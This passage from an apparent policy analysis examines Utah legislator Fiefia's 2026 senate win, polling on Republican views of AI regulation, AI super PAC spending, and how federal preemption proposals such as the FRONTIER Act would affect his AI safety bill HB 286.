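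Hard work and AI are also compatible explanations. Volunteers need something to talk about when they knock on doors, and Fiefia liked to talk about AI. His campaign may have persuaded people partly because it had a distinctive subject, which McCay's "vanilla" campaign lacked.

### Data centers are a different issue from AI models

Adams and Fiefia were involved in different disputes over AI, though reporters often cite Adams's defeat and Fiefia's victory together as signs of a backlash against it. Fiefia's HB 286 dealt with the risks of AI models. It contained nothing about where companies could build data centers or how much water they could use, and it would not have stopped Stratos.

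Utah politicians combined positions on AI regulation and data centers in several ways. Maloy had the support of a super PAC that favors safeguards on AI models and was neutral on data centers. She supported data centers and wanted them to use air cooling to save water. Ben McAdams, the Democratic congressional candidate whom Leading the Future's network supported, opposed Stratos while owning stock in another large AI data center in Utah, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*.

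Republican voters were also less hostile to Stratos than Adams's defeat might suggest. Morning Consult surveyed 802 Utah voters on May 15–18 for the Deseret News and the Hinckley Institute. Overall, 53% opposed the project and 30% supported it, but Republicans favored it by 45% to 36%. Still, 60% of Republicans said the economic benefits of new data centers did not outweigh the costs to Utah's water and energy. KSL's *Utahns' love/hate relationship with artificial intelligence* reported that the same survey found Republicans more supportive of AI itself than other voters were.

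Adams lost a Republican primary over a project that more Utah Republicans supported than opposed in a poll a month earlier. The poll covered the whole state, and primary voters in his district may have felt differently. It also did not measure anger at how MIDA had approved the project or at Adams's donations. That anger seems to have hurt him as much as opposition to the buildings themselves.

The two kinds of opposition overlap somewhat. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters across the country on June 10–11 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the pollster offered safety standards as an alternative (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Some people who want to ban data centers may therefore be uneasy about AI more broadly. That unease could have made them receptive to Fiefia,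 but it does not mean they voted for him because of it.

### What the polls say about Republicans and AI

Polls consistently found that Republicans want more AI regulation, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

Riccardi's AP profile cited a poll in which roughly 6 in 10 Republicans wanted more government involvement. That poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 1,397 American adults by telephone on March 19–23 whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not." Among Republicans, 59% said it was not and 23% said it was. The question did not distinguish between state and federal government, so a Republican who agreed with the White House that Congress should write one national standard could have given the same answer as Fiefia.

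The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Even with the middle option available, a narrow majority of Republicans (53%) said "too little," while 39% said "about the right amount" and 7% said "too much," according to the center's *AI Topline*.

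The debate over HB 286 included a claim that 90% of Utah voters supported it. The figure came from a January 2026 poll that Public Opinion Strategies conducted for Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which were both working to pass the bill. According to Fiefia's press release in Utah Policy, the poll asked whether AI developers should have to adopt safety protocols that would "manage critical risks and protect children," and 90% were in favor, including 76% who were strongly in favor. Neither the press release nor the Deseret News article about the poll gives the sample size.

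The release's headline goes too far in saying that 90% "support the bill." As the release describes it, the poll question was about safety protocols that protect children, which few people seem likely to oppose, and it did not mention costs to companies, fines or any objection from the White House. The result shows that the goal of HB 286 was popular. The same poll provides better evidence on the political dispute, finding that 61% of Utah voters opposed Trump's order against state AI laws.

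The Institute for Family Studies, which supported HB 286, polled 6,200 American voters in December 2025, including more than 500 in Utah. Its *Utah Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of the state's Republicans and 68% of its Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. This finding comes closest to Fiefia's argument about states' rights. But the pollsters asked before he unveiled HB 286 and before the White House attacked it, so they could not measure whether Republicans would side with him against the administration. The Republican part of a 500-person sample would also have a fairly large margin of error.

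In a survey from the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, Y2 Analytics interviewed 1,147 Utah voters online from January 27 to February 9, 2026. *Utah & AI* (Monson, 2026) reports that between 73% and 87% supported some regulation of AI in every area of life except the family, where the question may have confused people. But when asked who should be responsible for keeping children safe with AI, respondents overwhelmingly put parents first, then technology companies and schools. They gave state and federal governments the least responsibility, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name parents.

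Monson takes this to mean that voters want general guidelines that support parents without intruding on them. That reading is reasonable, but it is not clear evidence against HB 286, which would have placed duties on technology companies, not families. It does suggest that Fiefia was wise to talk about helping parents, since a Republican who seemed to want the state to raise people's children would probably have done less well.

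In May, the industry-backed group Leading the Future commissioned an online survey of 1,000 registered voters from RMG Research. It found that 60% of Republicans had positive views of AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. This is consistent with the other polls, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still want the companies that build it to follow some rules. Fiefia says he believes more or less the same thing.

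### Other races with AI money

If AI were deciding Republican votes in 2026, its effect should be visible in races where super PACs spent heavily on the issue. The obvious race to compare with Fiefia's is Maloy's, but she could easily have won without super PAC help. After winning her 2024 primary by fewer than 200 votes, she beat Lyman by 31 points with support from Defending Our Values, a super PAC that favors AI safeguards. She also had Trump's endorsement, a redrawn district and an opponent who Morgan thought had lost his political influence.

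The advertising also suggests that AI groups doubt that their own issue wins votes. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad for McAdams in Utah said he "fought back against MAGA," while another in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Strategists would presumably have talked more about AI policy if they thought it would win the most votes.

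Alex Bores's loss in his New York Democratic primary is weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulation, because both he and the winner, Micah Lasher, supported it. Lasher had co-sponsored the state AI safety bill that Bores backed and supported a moratorium on data centers, Axios reported. He won with 39% and told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would take his cues from neither, according to Fortune (2026).

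Spending on Bores was exceptional. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the super PACs' money through most of October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Fortune put the total in his race at $27 million, perhaps because it counted more groups. By contrast, no one has reported an AI advertising campaign in District 18.

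Leading the Future did very well in Republican primaries elsewhere, so the AI industry's support did not keep Republicans from winning primaries for Congress. Axios reported in May that all three of its Republican candidates in Texas and North Carolina had won in March, and that it had just spent $1.1 million helping two more win in Georgia. It was also backing Representative Andy Barr in Kentucky's Senate race. A news article reposted by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later counted 25 primary wins among the network's 28 candidates, with two races still to come and one loss, by Illinois Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr.

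A super PAC can build a record like that by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fox News noted that Trump had already endorsed some of Leading the Future's choices. Public First Action, the opposing network, had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Public opinion on AI could not have favored both networks, but both could choose likely winners.

White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries won all their safe races, but that most of their money in close contests went to losing candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the AI industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so,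 and Republicans generally did badly that month.

### How many votes AI would have had to move

Support for AI regulation affects an election only if enough people base their vote on it. A Republican who wants AI regulation may care more about property taxes, may not know that the candidates disagree about AI, or may have preferred Fiefia already. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 49% of Democrats. In addition, 63% of Republicans said they knew only some things or hardly anything about AI.

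Fiefia won by 3,950 votes, so he and McCay would have tied if 1,975 of Fiefia's voters had chosen McCay instead. For AI to have decided the primary, at least 28% of Fiefia's voters must have preferred him to McCay because of it. If those voters would otherwise have stayed home, the number needed rises to 3,950, or 56% of his total.

Either figure is very high for a single issue in a state senate race. None of the polls appears to have asked Utah Republicans whether AI would decide their vote, but it seems to have ranked below other issues. In the Utah Foundation's surveys, the public repeatedly ranked affordability and politicians who ignore voters among its top concerns. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. That summer, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* concluded that candidates were not clearly winning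 or losing on AI alone.

The AI issue could still have helped Fiefia in ways that such a poll would miss. It gave a first-term representative an unusual amount of news coverage and a subject on which he sounded like an expert. Voters who knew nothing about HB 286 might have remembered him as the man from Google who wanted to protect children. His quarrel with the White House may have made him look independent when many Utahns thought politicians served other interests. These effects probably won him some votes, but hard campaigning, local complaints about McCay and distrust of the Legislature are together a more likely explanation for his 39-point margin. Fiefia would probably have won without the AI issue, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

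Nobody appears to have published an exit poll or a precinct-level study of District 18, so this explanation of the vote remains a judgment. Morgan said he and other analysts would examine precinct results in Adams's race. A similar study of Fiefia's race could compare the neighborhoods he already represented in the House with the rest of the district, which would help separate his personal popularity from McCay's weakness. It could not show how much AI mattered, because precinct results don't record why people voted as they did. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the district's Republicans what they knew about HB 286 and whether they would have voted for Fiefia without it.

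## What Fiefia can do in the state senate, and what Congress could forbid

When the Utah Legislature convenes on January 19, 2027, Fiefia will join a Senate that has lost its president and its majority leader. He can introduce a bill like HB 286 again, and it would probably face less resistance in the Senate than it would have in 2026. But the House leaders who shelved HB 286 are still in office, and members of Congress have proposed barring states from imposing most of the duties in that bill.

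### The new Senate leaders

Kirk Cullimore, who received the White House's letter about HB 286, lost his seat in November. Many people had expected him to succeed Stuart Adams as Senate president. He conceded to Shana Anderson, a Democrat, when she led by more than 3,600 votes, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*. Anderson objected to his support for school vouchers and a law on public unions, so his defeat is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. But the Senate has lost its leading Republican on AI policy, who thought HB 286 went too far.

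On November 6, Republican senators chose Evan Vickers, a pharmacist from Cedar City, as the next Senate president. Nobody contested the choice, according to McCann (2026), in *‘We’ve got to do a better job’*. Vickers expects water, housing and rural needs to be central issues, according to Huntsman (2026), in *Southern Utah Senator Chosen To Lead Chamber*. That list does not include AI, but the Senate's announcement, reproduced in Iron County Today's *Evan Vickers Selected as Utah Senate President for 2027–2028* (2026), mentions protecting children online among the chamber's recent work. Vickers also promised every member "a meaningful voice," which ought to help a newcomer, though most new presidents would promise the same.

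Michael McKell's promotion may help Fiefia more. McKell, who sponsored HB 286 in the Senate, will be majority whip, the chamber's third-ranking Republican. He has not said whether he would sponsor a similar bill.

After the June primary, Ginos (2026) reported in *Local legislators say shake-up in Senate won’t directly impact county* that the Senate would have six newcomers in January, which Senator Todd Weiler called "unprecedented." Cullimore and the chamber's only third-party senator also lost in November, so at least eight of the 29 senators will be new.

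That is enough to change the result on HB 438, Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, which fell three votes short of a majority in March. Fiefia would supply one of the missing votes, unless McCay was among the 12 senators who voted for it. Democrats, who may be more willing than Republicans to regulate chatbots, have also gained two seats, but Republicans still have a Senate supermajority and can defeat any bill they dislike.

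### The committees and the House

The House sent HB 286 to its Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, and a new version could well go to the Senate committee of the same name. Stephanie Hollist, who beat Adams in the primary, will chair it. KSL's *Incoming lawmaker who unseated Utah Senate president tapped as committee chair* reports that she is the only incoming freshman in either chamber to lead a standing committee. The Utah Senate's *Committees Assignments for 2025-2026* lists six members for the committee in the last Legislature, and three of them, Adams, Ann Millner and Jerry Stevenson, are leaving. Hollist's race against Adams was largely about a data center, so we can't infer from it what she thinks of safety plans for AI models.

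The Business and Labor Committee is another possibility. Vickers chaired it for the past two years. Cullimore and McCay were both members, so it too will have lost two skeptics of AI regulation.

House leadership has changed less. Mike Schultz, who suggested that HB 286 would tell the federal government what to do on national security, remains speaker. Casey Snider, who moved to circle the bill, remains majority leader. In 2026 the White House could stop HB 286, a House bill, by raising concerns among senators. In 2027 Fiefia will be sponsoring Senate bills, and the administration could try to stop them in the House by writing to Schultz.

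Fiefia will also need a House member to carry his bills. Candice Pierucci, the House majority whip, is also from Herriman, but she has not offered to do so. The House Rules Committee, which held HB 286 in the bill's last days, will have Neil Walter as chair and Rob Bishop as vice chair, according to Utah Policy's *Speaker Mike Schultz announces committee assignments for 2027-2028 term* (2026). Bishop, a former congressman, will also chair the House Federalism Committee, which might be receptive to Fiefia's states' rights argument whatever its members think of AI.

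Democrats took 16 House seats from Republicans, who lost their supermajority there for the first time in decades. Republicans still have a clear majority, so Fiefia cannot get a bill through the House without votes from many of Schultz's members.

### Fiefia's plans for 2027

Fiefia has promised to keep working on AI but has not committed to a particular bill. After the primary, he told Axios that the Senate would give him "a larger opportunity to keep working on the issues" he had focused on from the start. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether he would bring a frontier AI bill to the Senate in 2027. The question appeared in its promotion for a December 1 panel in Washington on federal preemption and state AI laws, where Fiefia was to speak.

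He may also work on AI in political campaigns. *It's too late for the midterms* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reported in August that Utah lawmakers were looking to the 2027 session to put guardrails on it. KUER filed the story under Fiefia's name, which suggests he is one of them. Rules about campaign ads would be easier to pass than HB 286 because they would place no duties on how companies train their models, but they would not address the risks that bill covered.

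Legislators have been willing to pass AI bills of this narrower kind. In 2026 they sent nine to the governor, on subjects such as deepfakes, schools and consumer protection (KSL, *Utah businesses adapt to AI as lawmakers work on new rules*). In September the state's AI office was still studying where Utah might need more rules (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). Fiefia based HB 438 on the office's recommendations and could do so again.

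He also has an earlier law to defend, the Digital Choice Act. In 2026 the Legislature passed a follow-up bill that delayed the act's start date to July 1, 2027, so the coming session is the last regular one before social media companies have to comply. If those companies want the law weakened or delayed again, they will probably ask this winter.

### Cox and Curtis ask for federal rules

In September 2026, two of Utah's most senior Republicans moved closer to Fiefia's position. But both wanted Congress to act, and neither asked the Utah Legislature to revive HB 286.

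On Monday, September 14, Governor Spencer Cox published an open letter calling on Congress to set guardrails for the development of advanced AI models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The letter also addressed AI labs and other states. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that Cox wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, and that Trump was attacking AI guardrails at the time.

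HB 286 contained both of those things. In February, Cox had defended states' right to protect children from AI products. By September he also wanted someone to regulate AI development, though he still did not say that states should. His position makes it harder for Utah Republicans to argue that the substance of HB 286 was unreasonable, but it also gives them a respectable reason to leave the subject to Washington.

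Two days later, Senator John Curtis and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, issued a joint statement. They asked congressional leaders to schedule public hearings with AI developers and others so that Congress could negotiate a framework for regulating AI development. KSL's *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reports that Curtis wanted the United States to keep its "competitive edge" but said that AI must "remain fully under human control."

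Curtis asked for less than Cox did. His statement proposed no safety plan, deadline or penalty, whereas HB 286 had included all three. Hearings are a sensible first step toward a federal law, but they place no duties on companies. Senate Majority Leader John Thune would not commit even to hearings, saying it "remains to be seen."

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Thune will not control the Senate's schedule after January. Curtis and Blunt Rochester both sit on the Commerce Committee, which oversees AI safety standards, and her fellow Democrats will now run it. The two senators have a better chance of getting their hearings than they did in September.

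### The Great American AI Act and the letter against it

The first of the two main federal proposals is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June. It would preempt state laws "related to AI development" for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

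The draft's three-year preemption of state laws is much shorter than the ten-year moratorium Congress considered in 2025, but three years is still a long time in AI. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the group is right, states would have to stop regulating AI development before the federal government had an adequate replacement, an outcome Fiefia has objected to since 2025.

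The June 16 letter that Fiefia signed opposed this freeze. The signers, from 42 states, predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws. They objected partly to the wording. A company could argue that almost any rule about an AI product is related to its development, since the company would have to train or adjust the model to comply. Even if the company lost, the state might be unable to enforce the rule during the lawsuit.

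Utah's lawyers would have trouble defending a law like HB 286 against such a freeze, because its public safety plan concerned development, despite Fiefia's assurances that it didn't. The child protection plan would be easier to defend, since it concerned chatbots the company was offering to the public.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on July 23, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the Great American AI Act. Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

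The FRONTIER Act would put duties on frontier developers that vary with their size. They include:

- model cards, which are documents describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it;
- a framework for managing risks;
- independent audits;
- incident reports;
- continuing assessments of catastrophic risk.

Much of this resembles HB 286, but it is stricter on audits, which Fiefia had dropped from his own proposal.

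The FRONTIER Act's preemption provision, Section 9(b), would bar states from imposing obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A savings clause would exempt state rules that protect minors from this ban.

The Great American AI Act would freeze a broad and rather vague class of state laws for a limited time. The FRONTIER Act would instead take three specific subjects away from the states and regulate them federally. Fiefia can object to the FRONTIER Act because he prefers state enforcement, but he can't complain that it would leave those subjects unregulated.

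### What Section 9(b) would leave of HB 286

If Utah passed HB 286 unchanged and Congress then passed the FRONTIER Act, a court would have to consider each duty in the Utah law separately. The results below are likely if the court applied the ban and the exception for minors as Broadband Breakfast describes them.

| Duty under HB 286 | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a public safety plan | Barred | The plan tells the public about catastrophic risks |
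| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk before releasing a model | Barred | Same subject as the plan |
| Report every three months on risks from internal use | Barred | Risk transparency, even though the reports go to the state |
| Report the theft of model weights, a loss of control and similar incidents | Barred | Incident reporting |
| Report a covered chatbot's harm to a minor | Survives | Exception for minors |
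| Publish and follow a child protection plan | Survives | Exception for minors |
| Publish summaries of risks to minors before releasing a model | Survives | Exception for minors |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risks | Unclear | Could count as risk transparency or as an ordinary rule against deception |
| Make no false statements about child safety | Probably survives | Exception for minors |
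| Leave whistleblowers unpunished | Unclear | An employment rule, but partly about revealing catastrophic risks |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for employees | Unclear | Same as for whistleblowers |

The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations of the duties that survived. The state AI office could still write its annual report to legislators, but it would have much less to report.

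The earlier example of how HB 286 would have worked, a company with $600 million in revenue and a popular chatbot, shows the difference. If the chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to self-harm, the company would still have to tell Utah within 15 days. If someone stole the weights of its best model, the company would not have to tell Utah, though it would probably have to report the theft to federal officials. If it fired an engineer for warning the state about that model, it is unclear whether the engineer could sue under Utah's law.

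The whistleblower provisions are the hardest to classify. They do not require the developer to publish or report anything, so on a plain reading they fall outside all three areas. But a company could argue that protecting an employee who reveals catastrophic risks is another way of forcing disclosure of those risks. That argument would be weaker if the employee had reported a threat to a child.

A company might also argue that the child protection plan is really a transparency rule that mentions minors. That argument should fail, because Congress would not need to exempt rules protecting minors unless the ban would otherwise cover some of them. A badly organized law would be a bigger danger for Utah. HB 286 put its duties on catastrophic risk and on children into the same sections on incident reports and risk summaries, so a court would have to separate the two sets of duties before it could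 save the parts about children.

Section 9(b) would therefore preserve most of what was original in HB 286 and remove most of what Fiefia had borrowed from California. The public would still have protection against catastrophic risks, because the federal duties would be similar and would add an audit. Utah would lose its own reports and its power to fine companies. How much that matters depends on how well federal officials enforce their law, and Fiefia has reason to doubt that an administration hostile to state AI rules would be eager to enforce national ones.

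### Trahan's reading of the preemption clause

A federal law can set either a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Section 9(b), as summarized above, looks like a ceiling on the subjects it covers. But Trahan's section-by-section explanation of November 19 seems to describe a floor because, according to Broadband Breakfast, it would let more protective state laws stand.

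If Trahan was describing a revised version of the proposal, states would have much more freedom than the July text gave them. If she was interpreting the July text, her view would count for less, because judges begin with the words of a statute. A cosponsor's explanation can help them interpret an ambiguous phrase, but it cannot make a law permit what its text bans. Obernolte's office might also disagree with her. According to the summary he and his colleagues released in July, the bill would set "uniform national standards" to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, and a law that lets every state go further would not do that.

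Even if Congress set only a minimum standard, HB 286 would not automatically survive, because Utah would have to show that its law was more protective. Utah could easily show this for the child protection plan if the federal law required nothing similar, but the public safety plan would be harder to defend. HB 286 did not require an audit, and a company could argue that the Utah plan was weaker than the federal rules and therefore preempted. Fiefia could respond by restoring the audit requirement, but TechNet and the White House would surely like the bill even less.

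### Why Fiefia will probably have to act before Congress does

Neither federal proposal is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). As of late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft at the end of November.

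The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Obernolte and Trahan would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, get it through two chambers under Democratic control, and secure either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Utah's session lasts only 45 days, so it will almost certainly end before any of this happens.

Fiefia will have to write his bills without knowing what Congress will allow, and a federal law could override them even after they pass. Until Congress acts, he would face the same obstacles as in 2026: an executive order that threatens Utah's federal funding, and House leaders who may not want to defy it.

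Fiefia's best option is probably to split HB 286 into separate bills. The child protection plan should come first, because it would survive Section 9(b) and is the part best covered by the administration's promises on child safety. McKell and Hollist could support it without taking a position on biological weapons or runaway models. A separate whistleblower bill would be riskier under Section 9(b), but Fiefia could quote the governor's letter in its favor.

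If Fiefia split the bill, the public safety plan would have very little chance in the Utah House without the child safety provisions to help it pass, and he might have to leave catastrophic risks to Congress for now. He could still introduce the plan as a third bill and let it fail, if only to have a text ready in case Congress does nothing. If he is willing to wait another year for the public safety plan, he could take HB 438 back to the Senate in January and see whether the new members will give it the votes it lacked.
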